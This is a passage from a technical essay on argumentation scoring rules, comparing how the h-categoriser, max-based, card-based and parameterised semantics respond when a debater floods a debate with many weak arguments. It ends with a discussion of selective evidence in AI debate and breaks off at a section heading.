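As the effort needed to produce each argument approaches zero, the best flood under the h-categoriser grows without limit, but the total effort still shrinks towards zero. Under DF-QuAD the best flood grows much more slowly, because 63 weak arguments already reduce the claim's strength to 0.02, leaving little to remove.

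A flooder could also spend her effort on one strong argument. Under the h-categoriser, flooding is the better choice for her when an argument of strength 0.9 takes more effort to produce than 18 weak ones. Language models make both strong and weak arguments easier to produce, so easier writing alone doesn't determine which option takes less effort. But a debater on the wrong side of a factual question may be unable to find a strong argument however hard she tries, while she can still produce weak ones.

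The defender is in a much worse position. Her hundred rebuttals of strength 0.9 raise the claim by 0.054 in total, or 0.00054 each. If a rebuttal takes effort worth more than that fraction of the stake, she does better not to answer the flood. A rebuttal to the single strong attacker would justify about 140 times as much effort. The first rebuttal to the flood raises the claim by 0.0003 and the hundredth by 0.0009, because weakening one attacker does little while many others remain. A defender who can make only a few rebuttals therefore gains the least from each. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues give a small example of the same effect: weakening a claim's only attacker from 1 to 0.9 raises the claim by 0.026, while strengthening an attacker from 0.1 to 0.19 lowers it by 0.069.

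If both sides keep arguing, the defender can maintain her position under the h-categoriser only if refuting an argument takes less than half as much effort as producing one. The Gish gallop works because refuting an argument usually takes more effort than producing it.

The judge's work is the easiest to overlook, since neither debater has to do it. A hundred arguments and a hundred rebuttals give the judge two hundred things to read, and a single argument too long to check can do similar damage. A judge who stops reading still has to give the unread arguments some score. In the voting system that Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues propose, an argument with no votes gets 0.5, and a hundred unread attacking arguments with that score would leave the claim at 0.01.

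When arguments are free to produce, flooding benefits a debater as long as weak arguments score above zero and she bears none of the costs she imposes on others. Charging her for each argument, whether through a fee for the judge's time or a loss of reputation when a point fails, has the same effect as a higher production cost. In this example, a charge above 0.024 of the stake per argument would stop the flood even if the text were free to produce.

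### When honesty is the best strategy

Economists call the design of rules for self-interested participants mechanism design. A good auction, for example, gives bidders no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applied this approach to debates. In its game, each debater privately holds a set of arguments, and all debaters submit arguments at the same time. The judge then computes Dung's grounded extension, the cautious set of accepted arguments, from everything submitted. The game is strategy-proof if no debater can do better than submitting exactly the arguments she holds, whatever the others do.

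Rahwan and Larson show that it is not strategy-proof in general. In their example, one debater holds arguments 1, 4 and 5, a second holds 2 and a third holds 3. Argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks both 4 and 5. If all three reveal everything they hold, the judge accepts 1 and 3, so the first debater gets one argument accepted. If she hides argument 1, then 2 survives and defeats 3, and the judge accepts both 4 and 5, so she gets two accepted instead of one.

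They assume that each debater wants as many of her own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face when a point fails. Then the game is strategy-proof exactly when no debater has an argument that attacks another of her own, either directly or through a chain of other people's arguments. The first debater doesn't meet this condition, because her argument 1 attacks 4 and 5 through 2 and 3.

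This result applies to hiding arguments but not to inventing them. Rahwan and Larson assume an outside verifier who can tell whether a debater could really make a given argument and who expels anyone caught inventing one. Such a verifier would also stop many floods, so assuming one leaves most of the flooding problem unaddressed.

In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009) later dropped the verifier and changed the debaters' aim, so that each wants one main argument accepted and uses her other arguments only to that end. If debaters can hide arguments but not invent them, a debater cannot gain by being dishonest when none of the arguments she holds attacks her main argument, directly or through a chain. If debaters can also submit arguments they do not hold, the theorem also requires that no argument outside a debater's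 own set defends her main argument, directly or through a chain.

The second condition almost never holds for a debater who can generate text. It would mean that nobody could write her another helpful reply to any of her opponents' objections. Even if the condition held, the theorem would show that lying is pointless only for debaters who pick their arguments from a fixed, finite collection, so it would not cover a flood.

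Both papers deal with grounded semantics. The result about hiding has a counterpart for graded scores, which follows from the theorem of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues about attached trees. Suppose a debater wants to raise one claim's score under the h-categoriser, the debate is a tree, and all her arguments lie on the claim's side. Each argument she adds then raises that score or leaves it unchanged, so she has no reason to hide any of them. The same reasoning applies to arguments she makes up. Every invented reply to one of the claim's attackers raises the score a little, so she always has a reason to add another, even a bad one, whereas in grounded semantics an invented reply helps only if it changes the verdict.

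### Hard to plan, easy to flood

Some election rules can be manipulated in principle, but working out how may take too much computation to be practical. *Logical mechanism design* (Rahwan and Larson, 2011) leaves open whether computational difficulty could keep debaters honest too. Several results suggest that playing a debate well is computationally difficult.

Arguing strategically is difficult because an argument can help the other side. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2014) retell a courtroom example in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*. A murder suspect says somebody stole his ID card, which investigators found near the scene. Accused of having been at the scene, he answers that he was at facility A at the time. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his claim that the card was stolen. His opponent could not have made that attack before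 he gave the alibi.

Each side in their game has private knowledge and must decide at every turn which part of it to use. They construct one case where a debater wins with a single short argument but loses if she plays everything she has, because one of her extra points gives her opponent a missing premise. In another, the short argument fails and playing everything wins. They prove that choosing a successful move is NP-complete. For such problems a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

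*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) proves the same for Dung-style graphs under grounded semantics. It also shows that if a debater has spied on her opponent and knows all his arguments, finding a strategy that beats every possible reply is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is even harder. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) shows that another kind of manipulation, choosing which perspectives count in a debate, is also NP-complete under grounded semantics.

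None of this does much to stop a crude flood. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the manipulator's own case may be easy. More importantly, the difficulty lies in choosing the right subset of arguments. A debater with a hundred arguments has about 10³⁰ subsets to choose from, and in the games of Governatori and colleagues and of Maher, choosing the wrong one can lose the game. Maher even advises playing as few arguments as possible, so that the opponent learns little. But under the h-categoriser, in a tree where all her arguments lie on her own side, the flooder already knows that playing all of them is best, so she only has to calculate the resulting score once to see whether it is enough.

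A direct flood is just as simple under the other three counting rules. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) proves that DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy satisfy weak monotonicity, so extra attackers and fewer supporters never make an argument stronger. The choices become hard again if an argument can be on both sides at once, as the suspect's alibi was. A flooder can avoid most of these hard choices by writing bland, unconnected points that her opponent can't use.

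### Simulated debates with a fixed stock of arguments

Most formal work on strategic debaters uses accepted-or-rejected verdicts, but some models use graded scores. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) gives each agent its own graph, base scores and scoring rule. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) represents a dialogue as a chain of graphs, and participants can keep adding arguments. The simulations by Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues come closest to testing how the h-categoriser behaves when people with different opinions supply the arguments.

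Each simulated debate had seven agents and a randomly generated tree of 20 arguments. Every agent knew a random part of the tree, from 2 arguments to all 20, and her opinion was the h-categoriser's score for the claim in that part. The public debate began with the claim alone, at a score of 1. At each step, an agent who found the public score too far from her opinion could add one argument that would bring it closer. An agent who was satisfied with the score could still add an argument if the score stayed within her comfort zone. Agents also learned arguments from one another, more readily when these favoured their own opinion. The debate ended when no agent had a move left.

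The researchers ran 1,000 debates for each of six hypotheses, first with equal weights for all arguments and then with agents voting on them. "Dissatisfaction" is the distance between an agent's opinion and the final public score. The "merged score" is the claim's score when all the agents' private graphs are combined. The correlations below run from −1 to 1.

| Hypothesis | Correlation without votes | Correlation with votes |
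|---|---|---|
| More learning brings the outcome closer to the merged score | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| A wider comfort zone leaves more agents content | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| More learning lowers average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| A larger group with identical arguments is less dissatisfied | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| An agent who knows more arguments is less dissatisfied | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| More learning brings final opinions closer together | −0.67 | −0.62 |

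The negative signs match the hypotheses, which predict that distance or dissatisfaction should fall. Only the first hypothesis failed, and only with voting. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues conclude that the h-categoriser can be meaningfully used in debates among many agents.

Two of the results bear on flooding. Agents who knew more arguments ended up closer to the outcome, while adding people with the same arguments had only a weak effect. This is what one would expect under a counting rule. Without votes, an argument enters the graph once however many people hold it, so a large group with few arguments counts the same as one person with those arguments, and loses to a single well-informed opponent.

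But the correlation of −0.41 is modest, and it need not reflect any power to sway the debate. An agent who knows 18 of the 20 arguments bases her opinion on nearly the whole tree, and the public debate tends to reveal much of the same tree, so she would often end up close to the outcome even if she never spoke. The figure with votes is also doubtful, because the paper prints identical correlations and significance values for both versions, although its text describes a slight fall in the correlations.

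The agents could not flood because they drew on a fixed stock of arguments and never invented new ones. In one of the paper's examples, two agents debate a claim that has two attackers. The first agent thinks the claim deserves 0.75 and is content with anything from 0.70 to 0.80. Both of her replies weaken the same attacker, and the debate ends with the claim at 0.43 because she has no arguments left. If she could invent arguments of the same weight, six more replies, three to each attacker, would raise the claim to 0.706, inside her comfort zone.

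## Scoring rules that do not count, and rules in between

Under a counting rule, every argument moves the score, so a debater gains from each one they can invent. Other rules remove this reward by basing the result on the strongest argument. Rules in between allow weak arguments to match a strong one, but only in much larger numbers. Amgoud and colleagues stated these three policies as exact principles.

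### Three ways to weigh number against strength

Doder, Amgoud and Vesic (2023), in *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, illustrate the choice with a buyer comparing two houses. The first house faces three objections, each with two replies. For example, one objection is that the house is far from the school, and the replies are that there is a metro station at the door and another school nearby. The second house faces only one objection, that it is very expensive, and this has no reply. Every argument has a base score of 1. The first house therefore has more attackers, but the second has the strongest one.

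Each of the three principles compares two arguments with the same base score. Only live attackers, meaning those with a final strength above 0, affect the comparison.

Under cardinality precedence, the argument with more live attackers is weaker, however weak those attackers are, so the first house loses. Amgoud and colleagues recommend this policy for the debate about the best YouTuber, although they admit that a celebrity's support makes a stronger argument than an ordinary viewer's.

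Under quality precedence, an argument is weaker than another if its strongest attacker is stronger, however many attackers the other has, so the second house loses. Amgoud and colleagues have in mind debates that require expertise. For example, if a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, asserts something that three students deny, we probably believe the medallist.

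Compensation is a much weaker requirement. It requires only one graph in which two arguments receive equal scores even though one has more live attackers and the other has the strongest attacker.

Amgoud and colleagues built one rule for each principle. The h-categoriser is their rule for compensation. Their weighted max-based rule, which satisfies quality precedence, replaces the sum in the h-categoriser with the strength of the strongest attacker. Their weighted card-based rule satisfies cardinality precedence:

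final strength = base score / (1 + number of attackers + average strength of the attackers)

Attackers with a base score of 0 do not count. The three rules give three different verdicts on the houses.

| Rule | Strength of each objection to the first house | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-based | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.333 |
| h-categoriser | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max-based | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

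The card-based rule is very easy to flood. The average in its formula can never exceed 1, so it cannot offset even one additional attacker, and two attackers of any positive strength always outweigh one. In the running example, where a claim starts at 0.5, the strong attacker of 0.9 lowers it to 0.172 and the hundred attackers of 0.05 lower it to 0.005. Answering the weak attackers barely helps, because a refuted attacker still counts as one attacker. Rebutting each of the hundred with an argument of strength 0.9 would raise the claim by about two millionths.

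Amgoud and colleagues prove that no two of the three principles are compatible. When one argument has more live attackers and another has the strongest attacker, the two precedence principles require opposite rankings. Compensation requires a tie in at least one such case, but both precedence principles forbid ties in all of them. Amgoud and Beuselinck (2021) state in *Equivalence of Semantics in Argumentation* that, as a result, any rule with cardinality precedence and any rule with quality precedence will rank some pair of arguments in opposite orders. The choice of rule may therefore decide who wins a close debate.

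### What quality precedence rules out

Quality precedence is a stronger condition than the example of the medallist suggests. Under the h-categoriser, the medallist also prevails if his argument has a strength of 0.9 and the three students' arguments have 0.2 each, since theirs add up to only 0.6. Under quality precedence, he would prevail even against three million students, and even if his argument were only slightly stronger than the best of theirs. For example, a claim with one attacker of strength 0.51 must be weaker than a claim with a hundred attackers of strength 0.50.

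It also conflicts with a set of principles that each look harmless. Amgoud and colleagues show that no rule can satisfy quality precedence together with all six of these:

- Independence: arguments with no connection to a claim do not affect it.
- Directionality: an argument affects a claim only if a chain of attacks leads from it to the claim.
- Equivalence: a claim's strength depends only on its base score and the strengths of its direct attackers.
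- Maximality: a claim without attackers keeps its base score.
- Resilience: a claim with a positive base score never falls to 0.
- Reinforcement: if a stronger attacker replaces a weaker one and the others stay the same, the claim gets weaker.

Quality precedence conflicts with Reinforcement because the scale does not have enough room for both. Consider claims with the same base score and two attackers each, where the stronger attacker has a strength of 0.6 and the weaker one has a strength between 0.1 and 0.5. By Reinforcement, a claim's strength falls as its weaker attacker gets stronger, so the strengths of these claims span a stretch of the scale. Every other value of the stronger attacker between 0.6 and 0.7 also gives a stretch. By quality precedence, every claim in the stretch for 0.61 must be weaker than every claim in the stretch for 0.6, and likewise for any other two values, so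 no two stretches can overlap. Each stretch therefore contains a fraction that no other stretch contains. But there are more real numbers between 0.6 and 0.7 than there are fractions, so the stretches cannot all fit.

Resilience is in the list because it excludes a trivial rule that reduces every argument with an attacker to 0. That rule would satisfy the other principles, since Reinforcement and quality precedence apply only where some strength is left.

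A designer who wants quality precedence will usually give up Reinforcement, so improving the second-best objection has no effect. This matters less when the second-best objection is one of a hundred fillers than when it is nearly as good as the best.

### Scoring only the strongest attacker

The max-based rule is:

final strength = base score / (1 + strength of the strongest attacker)

The calculation works as it does for the h-categoriser. In the town council example, the shopkeepers' objection of 0.8 initially lowers the proposal from 0.6 to 0.6 / 1.8, or 0.333, and the weaker objection about buses has no effect. The evidence from the neighbouring town lowers the shopkeepers' objection to 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, which raises the proposal to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. Better evidence about the shops alone would not raise the proposal further, because the objection about buses also has a strength of 0.5,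 so supporters would now have to answer both objections.

In the running example, the flood lowers the claim's strength to 0.5 / 1.05, or 0.476, whether it contains one argument or a million. The strong attacker lowers it to 0.263, and adding the flood changes nothing. A hundred weak replies to the strong attacker lower its strength only from 0.9 to 0.857, which raises the claim's strength to 0.269. Under the h-categoriser, the same replies raised it to 0.435. An honest debater can safely leave the flood unanswered, because removing it completely would gain her only 0.024.

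Since no attacker can have a strength above 1, no claim can lose more than half of its base score. Amgoud and colleagues consider this limit reasonable because only one attacker has any effect. But it also protects false claims, since one with a base score of 0.9 keeps 0.45 after a perfect refutation and still scores higher than an unchallenged rival that started at 0.4.

This limit comes from the formula, and other rules that depend only on the strongest attacker have different limits. The table compares the max-based rule with two others that Amgoud and Beuselinck list, where m is the strength of the strongest attacker. The figures are calculated from the formulas.

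| Rule | Final strength | After the flood | After the strong attacker | Lowest possible for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-based | base score / (1 + m) | 0.476 | 0.263 | 0.25 |
| Euler-max-based | base score × e^(−m) | 0.476 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| Trust-based | the smaller of base score and 1 − m | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The trust-based rule, which Célia da Costa Pereira and two colleagues proposed in 2011, stops the flood completely and still allows a decisive refutation. However, the claim also loses nothing to an attacker as strong as itself, at 0.5. Amgoud and colleagues object that an argument may keep its full strength under this rule despite a strong attacker. The rule doesn't quite satisfy quality precedence either, because attackers of 0.05 and 0.4 both leave the claim at 0.5. Such ties are enough for the rule to satisfy compensation.

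Rules that don't count attackers can disagree with each other, even if they satisfy the same principles. Amgoud and Beuselinck imagine a committee choosing between two job candidates, Carla and Paul. Suppose Carla's case has a base score of 1 and one attacker of strength 1, while Paul's has a base score of 0.45 and no attacker. The committee would hire Carla under the max-based rule, which scores her case 0.5 and Paul's 0.45, but Paul under the Euler-max-based rule, which scores her case 0.37 and leaves his at 0.45.

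The main drawback of all these rules is that they ignore weak evidence even when it is independent and should add up. Under the max-based rule, a second argument helps a debater only if it is better than her first, so she puts all her effort into a single impressive one. She can also pack many points into it. Suppose she has twenty minor objections that a judge would rate at 0.05 each. Filed separately, they leave the claim at 0.476. If she files them as one argument and the judge rates the whole at 0.6, the claim falls to 0.313. Under the h-categoriser, she would do better to file them separately, which would lower the claim to 0.25.

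Packing can be honest. If the twenty points are independent clues, combining them is the only way to give them their proper weight under this rule. Argumentation researchers use the term "accrual" for combining several reasons for the same conclusion into a single argument. Doder and colleagues distinguish it from compensation, in which the arguments stay separate. Accrual moves the adding up from the formula to the judge's rating, where it is harder to check. A long list of worthless points might still impress the judge, and the max-based rule does not protect against that.

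### An adjustable exchange rate

Doder and colleagues treat the choice between number and quality as a matter of degree. Their family of rules has one parameter, α, which can be any positive number:

final strength = base score / (1 + T)

T = (sum of the attackers' strengths, each raised to the power α)^min(1, 1/α)

When α is 1, the formula is the h-categoriser. When α is larger, raising the strengths to a power shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so weak attackers contribute less. Taking the root afterwards makes a single attacker count at its own strength. When α is below 1, the formula takes no root, and weak attackers contribute more than their strength.

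Doder and colleagues prove that the formula approaches the max-based rule as α grows without limit. They also prove that as α approaches 0, each live attacker contributes 1 regardless of its strength, so the final strength becomes the base score divided by one plus the number of live attackers. This second limit is a simpler version of the card-based rule.

The break-even count follows directly from the formula. If n attackers each have strength s, the sum inside the brackets is n × s^α. For one attacker of strength d, it is d^α. The outer power is the same in both cases, so the two sides match when n × s^α = d^α, which gives:

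n = (d / s)^α

The strong attacker in the running example is 18 times as strong as a weak one, so matching it takes 18 weak attackers when α is 1 and 324 (18²) when α is 2.

| α | Weak attackers needed to match the strong one | Claim after the strong attacker | Claim after the flood of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.257 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.263 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 324 | 0.263 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 0.263 | 0.406 |
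| 5 | about 1.9 million | 0.263 | 0.444 |
| no limit (max-based) | no number is enough | 0.263 | 0.476 |

A designer can also decide first how many weak attackers should equal a strong one, and then solve for α. Doder and colleagues prove that for any two groups of attackers in which the larger group is uniformly weaker, exactly one value of α makes them equal. For a thousand arguments of strength 0.05 to match one of strength 0.9, α has to be about 2.39.

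Values of α above 1 have an advantage over both extremes. Under the h-categoriser, ten good attackers of 0.5 lower the claim to 0.083, and so does the flood. When α is 2, the ten good attackers lower it to 0.194 and the flood only to 0.333. The flood then has less effect than a long case made of good arguments, and the long case still has more weight than any one of its arguments would have alone. The max-based rule would ignore nine of the ten good arguments and leave the claim at 0.333.

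But a debater can still win with a large enough flood at any finite α. When α is at least 1, n attackers of strength s give T = s × n^(1/α), which grows without limit as n does. Halving the claim's score takes 20^α arguments of strength 0.05, which is 20 when α is 1, 400 when it is 2 and 8,000 when it is 3. Reducing the claim to a tenth of its base score takes 180 such arguments when α is 1 and 32,400 when it is 2. A program that generates text could produce this many arguments far more easily than a human speaker could.

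A higher α therefore makes flooding more expensive but not impossible, and the protection weakens as arguments get cheaper to produce. If the cost per argument falls to a tenth, a flooder can buy ten times as many for the same money, and the designer has to raise α by about 0.8 to keep the total cost of matching the strong attacker unchanged. Each increase also reduces the weight of honest evidence that comes in small pieces.

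A high α makes the judge's ratings of weak arguments more important as well. Under the h-categoriser, rating them at 0.1 instead of 0.05 halves the number needed to match the strong attacker. When α is 2, the same change cuts the number by three quarters, from 324 to 81, and when α is 3, it cuts the number by seven eighths, from 5,832 to 729. A flooder facing such a rule gains more from making each argument slightly stronger than from writing more of them. When α is 2, doubling the strength of every argument helps her as much as writing four times as many.

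### One unanswered attack

Dung's semantics do not count attackers either. In their cautious version, a claim with a hundred attackers is accepted as long as accepted arguments defeat all of them. Defeated attackers have no effect, so one general reply that defeats all hundred is enough to restore the claim. Under the h-categoriser, by contrast, the flood kept about half its strength after such a reply.

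The max-based rule shares part of this behaviour. Amgoud and Beuselinck prove that when all base scores are 1, it ranks one argument strictly above another whenever the cautious version of Dung's procedure does. It also separates arguments that Dung's procedure leaves tied. The h-categoriser, however, can reverse Dung's ranking. Suppose one claim has a hundred attackers that each have a decisive reply, and another has a single attacker that nobody has answered. Dung's procedure accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The max-based rule ranks them in the same order, with scores of 0.667 and 0.5, but the h-categoriser gives the first claim 0.02 and the second 0.5.

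The weakness of Dung's semantics is that a single unanswered attack defeats the claim. A flood then works by exhausting the opponent, as spreading does in competitive debate. Suppose an honest debater can answer any of the weak attacks but has a 2% chance of missing each one, because she overlooks it or runs out of time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of n attacks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For 10 attacks this is 18%, for 35 it is just over half, and for 100 it is about 87%. To keep the risk below 5% against 100 attacks, she would have to miss no more than about one attack in 2,000.

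Base scores can block some of these attacks before the calculation begins. Amgoud and colleagues describe versions of Dung's semantics that delete an attack whenever the attacker has a lower base score than its target. In the running example, all hundred weak attacks disappear, since 0.05 is below the claim's 0.5, and the flood has no effect even if nobody answers it. The attack from the argument scored 0.9 remains and defeats the claim. But an unanswered attacker with a base score of 0.51 would also defeat it completely, so the flooder would instead try to get just one argument rated above the claim.

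Errors in the ratings create the same problem for the max-based rule, because its strongest attacker is the one that the judge rates highest. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of mistaking a worthless argument for one of strength 0.9. A hundred worthless arguments then have an 87% chance of producing at least one such mistake, again if the mistakes are independent. Any such mistake lowers the claim's score to 0.263, so its average score is about 0.29 instead of 0.476. The max-based rule is immune to a flood only if the judge reliably recognises weak arguments, because otherwise each additional argument makes a mistake more likely.

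Grossi and Modgil (2018), in *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation*, show how to soften Dung's requirement with two whole-number settings, m and n, still without base scores. An argument counts as defended if at most m − 1 of its attackers have fewer than n counter-attackers in the defending set. Setting both to 1 gives Dung's original condition, in which every attacker needs at least one counter-attacker. Raising n makes the condition stricter, while raising m makes it more tolerant by letting a few attacks go unanswered.

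Grossi and Modgil designed this to grade how well an argument is defended, not to resist flooding, but the tolerance helps against a flood of known size. If m is 6, the honest debater can miss five attacks. With a 2% chance of missing each one, her risk of missing more than five out of a hundred is about 1.5%, compared with 87% for missing at least one. Against 500 attacks, her risk of missing more than five is about 93%. Any fixed tolerance fails against a large enough flood because the expected number of misses grows with the number of attacks. The designer could raise m in proportion, but a claim can already survive five decisive, unanswered objections when m is 6, and a higher m would let it survive more.

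### Supporters and different rules for each side

Most of this theory covers only attacks. *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) extends the three principles to graphs with supporters. It gives every argument two scores instead of one: acceptability, which starts at the base score and rises with the argument's supporters, and rejectability, which starts at 0 and rises with its attackers. An argument's influence on others depends on its acceptability divided by one plus its rejectability, so refuting a supporter or an attacker reduces its influence.

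The conflict between the principles remains in this setting. Wang and Shen again find that compensation is incompatible with each of the other two, and that quality and cardinality precedence clash once some basic principles are in place. They propose one rule for each policy. In every case, rejectability is X / (1 + X), and only X differs. For the quality-based rule, X is the influence of the strongest attacker. For the cardinality-based rule, it is the number of attackers plus their average influence. For the hybrid rule, it is the number of attackers plus the sum of their influences. Applied to the running example, the formulas give these results:

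| Rule | Rejectability after the strong attacker | Rejectability after the flood | Weak attackers needed to outweigh the strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-based | 0.474 | 0.048 | no number is enough |
| Cardinality-based | 0.655 | 0.990 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 0.655 | 0.991 | 2 |

The hybrid rule gives almost no protection against flooding, although it is meant as a compromise between quality and number. Each live attacker adds 1 to X for being there and at most 1 more for its influence, so two attackers of any strength outweigh any single attacker. The rule still satisfies compensation because larger groups can tie, as when three attackers of 0.1 match two of 0.65. Satisfying compensation is therefore a very poor guide to how easily a debater can flood a rule.

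The same formulas apply to supporters. A hundred supporters at 0.05 each raise a claim's acceptability from 0.5 to 0.524 under the quality-based rule and to 0.995 under the hybrid one. All three rules reach a definite result even when arguments attack or support each other in circles, which many earlier rules for such graphs do not guarantee. But Wang and Shen leave combining acceptability and rejectability into one score to future work, so a judge who has to name a winner still needs a way to compare, say, a claim that is high on both with one that is low on both.

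Wang and Shen criticise an earlier rule, which considers only the strongest supporter and attacker, for not being open-minded. Their own quality-based rule has a similar limit, because it never gives a rejectability above 0.5. A rule can ignore the number of arguments without having this limit. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) proposes two rules for graphs with supporters and claims that both are open-minded, whether they add strengths or use only the strongest.

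All these rules treat the two sides alike. In *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Munro, Bloch and Lesot (2026) allow different formulas for combining attackers, combining supporters, and combining the two results with the base score. They argue that some settings call for unequal treatment. For instance, under the presumption of innocence, a judge should demand more or stronger arguments from the prosecution than from the defence.

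Scoring attackers and supporters by different rules could also limit flooding by one side, but it leaves the other side free to flood. Suppose a designer counts only the strongest attacker, combines supporters with DF-QuAD's formula, and then applies DF-QuAD's final step. If each side files a hundred arguments of 0.05, the attack total is 0.05 and the support total is 0.994, so a claim that started at 0.5 rises to 0.972. If DF-QuAD's formula were used for both sides, the claim would stay at 0.5.

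Munro and colleagues tested 512 new combinations of formulas and three established rules (DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy) on one invented graph. The main claim had a base score of 0.5 and fairly balanced arguments for and against it. The established rules gave it 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50, while the new combinations gave scores across the whole range from 0 to 1. One combination that used only the weakest attacker but let supporters accumulate gave 0.80, and one that did the reverse gave 0.25. The test did not involve flooding, but it suggests that anyone allowed to choose the formulas after seeing the arguments can get almost any score.

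They also question whether an extra attacker should always help the attacking side, since a stupid argument can damage the credibility of the people who make it. One of their formulas has this effect. It combines two strengths x and y into:

xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy)

Under this formula, strengths above 0.5 reinforce each other and strengths below 0.5 weaken each other. Two attackers of 0.9 combine to 0.988, while two of 0.05 combine to 0.003. A flood of weak arguments would therefore be weaker than any one of them alone. A debater with one strong argument would also have a good reason not to add filler, because adding a single attacker of 0.05 to one of 0.9 reduces the total to 0.32.

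However, a debater could exploit this penalty by filing one weak objection to her own claim, which would remove most of the force of her opponent's best argument. To prevent this, the judge would have to know which side filed each argument and combine only those filed by the attacking side. The formula also has a sharp threshold at 0.5. If the judge rates each argument in a flood at 0.51, the arguments reinforce each other, and 55 of them outweigh the attacking argument rated 0.9.

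## When many arguments are really one

The scoring rules described so far don't adjust for what arguments have in common. A hundred copies of one objection count as much as a hundred separate objections of equal strength. A judge who could tell the two cases apart could let independent evidence add up and still ignore a flood of copies.

### When weak evidence adds up

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a judge hears twenty pieces of evidence for it. Each is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. If the pieces are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which gives a probability of about 97%. If all twenty restate one source, the judge has a single piece of evidence, and the probability is only about 55%. If they restate four independent sources, it is about 67%. The probability therefore depends on the number of independent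 sources, which a list of arguments may not show.

Argumentation researchers have long disagreed about whether arguments should accrue. In 1991, the philosopher John Pollock found it natural to think that arguments that fail separately could succeed together, but he rejected the idea. Verheij disagreed in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation* (1995) and let groups of arguments defeat other groups. Two witnesses together might then outweigh an alibi that would outweigh either one alone.

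Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005) treats accrual as a form of inference that combines several reasons into a new argument. The combination can be weaker than its parts. For example, two witnesses who use exactly the same words may be less convincing together than either would be alone, because they have probably rehearsed. A rule that adds strengths cannot represent this. But Prakken's approach requires considering every subset of the reasons, about a million for twenty reasons and about 10³⁰ for a flood of a hundred. His later paper *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and BAFs* examines how far the usual semantics for graphs with supporters agree with a more detailed model that includes accrual.

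All this assumes that an argument's strength measures evidence, but it is often unclear whether it does. Prakken's *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* distinguishes three things strength could mean. Logical strength is how well the premises, and the other available arguments, support the conclusion. Dialectical strength is how well the argument is defended in a discussion that may still be going on. Rhetorical strength is how well it persuades an audience. Twenty copies of an argument add nothing to its logical strength, but if repetition persuades people, a score meant to predict persuasion should rise with each copy.

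Prakken also gives cases where counting misleads even though nobody repeats anything. Suppose one argument has a single premise, which one person supports. A second argument has two premises, but both of its supporters back the same one. A rule that counts supporters ranks the second argument higher, even though one of its premises has no support. Counting attackers can also mislead, since an argument with two attackers that its defenders can answer may be in a better position than one with a single unanswerable attacker.

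### Evidence that one side selects

Independent evidence can still mislead a judge if a debater chooses which parts to show. Suppose the claim is that new traffic lights shorten journeys. If it is true, journeys are faster than before on 60% of days, and if it is false, on 50%. A fast day is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a slow day is 0.8 times as likely. If a debater presents twenty fast days, how strongly they support the claim depends on how she selected them.

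| What the judge knows about the twenty fast days | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| They are the only days on record | 97% |
| The debater picked them from 40 days | 62% |
| The debater picked them from 200 days | 50% |
| She picked them from 40 days, and the other 20 were slow | 31% |

With 40 days to search, she has a 93% chance of finding at least twenty fast ones if the claim is true and a 56% chance if it is false. Finding them multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.6. With 200 days, she is almost certain to find twenty either way, so presenting them shows almost nothing. Likewise, a debater's plausible arguments show almost nothing if the debater could write them for any claim.

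Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a judge who ignores this problem. In their model, two debaters take turns revealing true facts, and the judge will hear only a limited number. He updates correctly on each fact but treats it as if nobody had selected it. If the facts are independent evidence, their effects on the log odds add up, and each debater does best to reveal the facts that help her most. The judge's final error is then the difference between the evidence each side had no time to present.

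This error can be large even if nobody lies. Suppose the record contains 120 fast days and 80 slow ones, which together make the claim about 98% likely. If each side presents 20 days, the judge ends at 31%, because one slow day counts slightly more against the claim than one fast day counts for it. If each side presents 80 days, he ends at about 4%. The opponent has then run out of slow days, and the remaining 40 fast ones bring the judge to the correct 98%. The honest debater's case rests entirely on having more weak evidence than her opponent, so she needs the judge to hear nearly all of it.

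Kovařík and Carey also give a limit on the error when the debaters present their strongest facts first and the judge knows how many facts matter. No unseen fact can be stronger than the last ones the judge heard. In the traffic example, with twenty days from each side, this limit is far too loose to be useful, since 160 weak facts could still move the odds almost anywhere. They list selective evidence among the possible failures of debate and suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this might be even harder to judge than the original question.

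### Discounting for overlap

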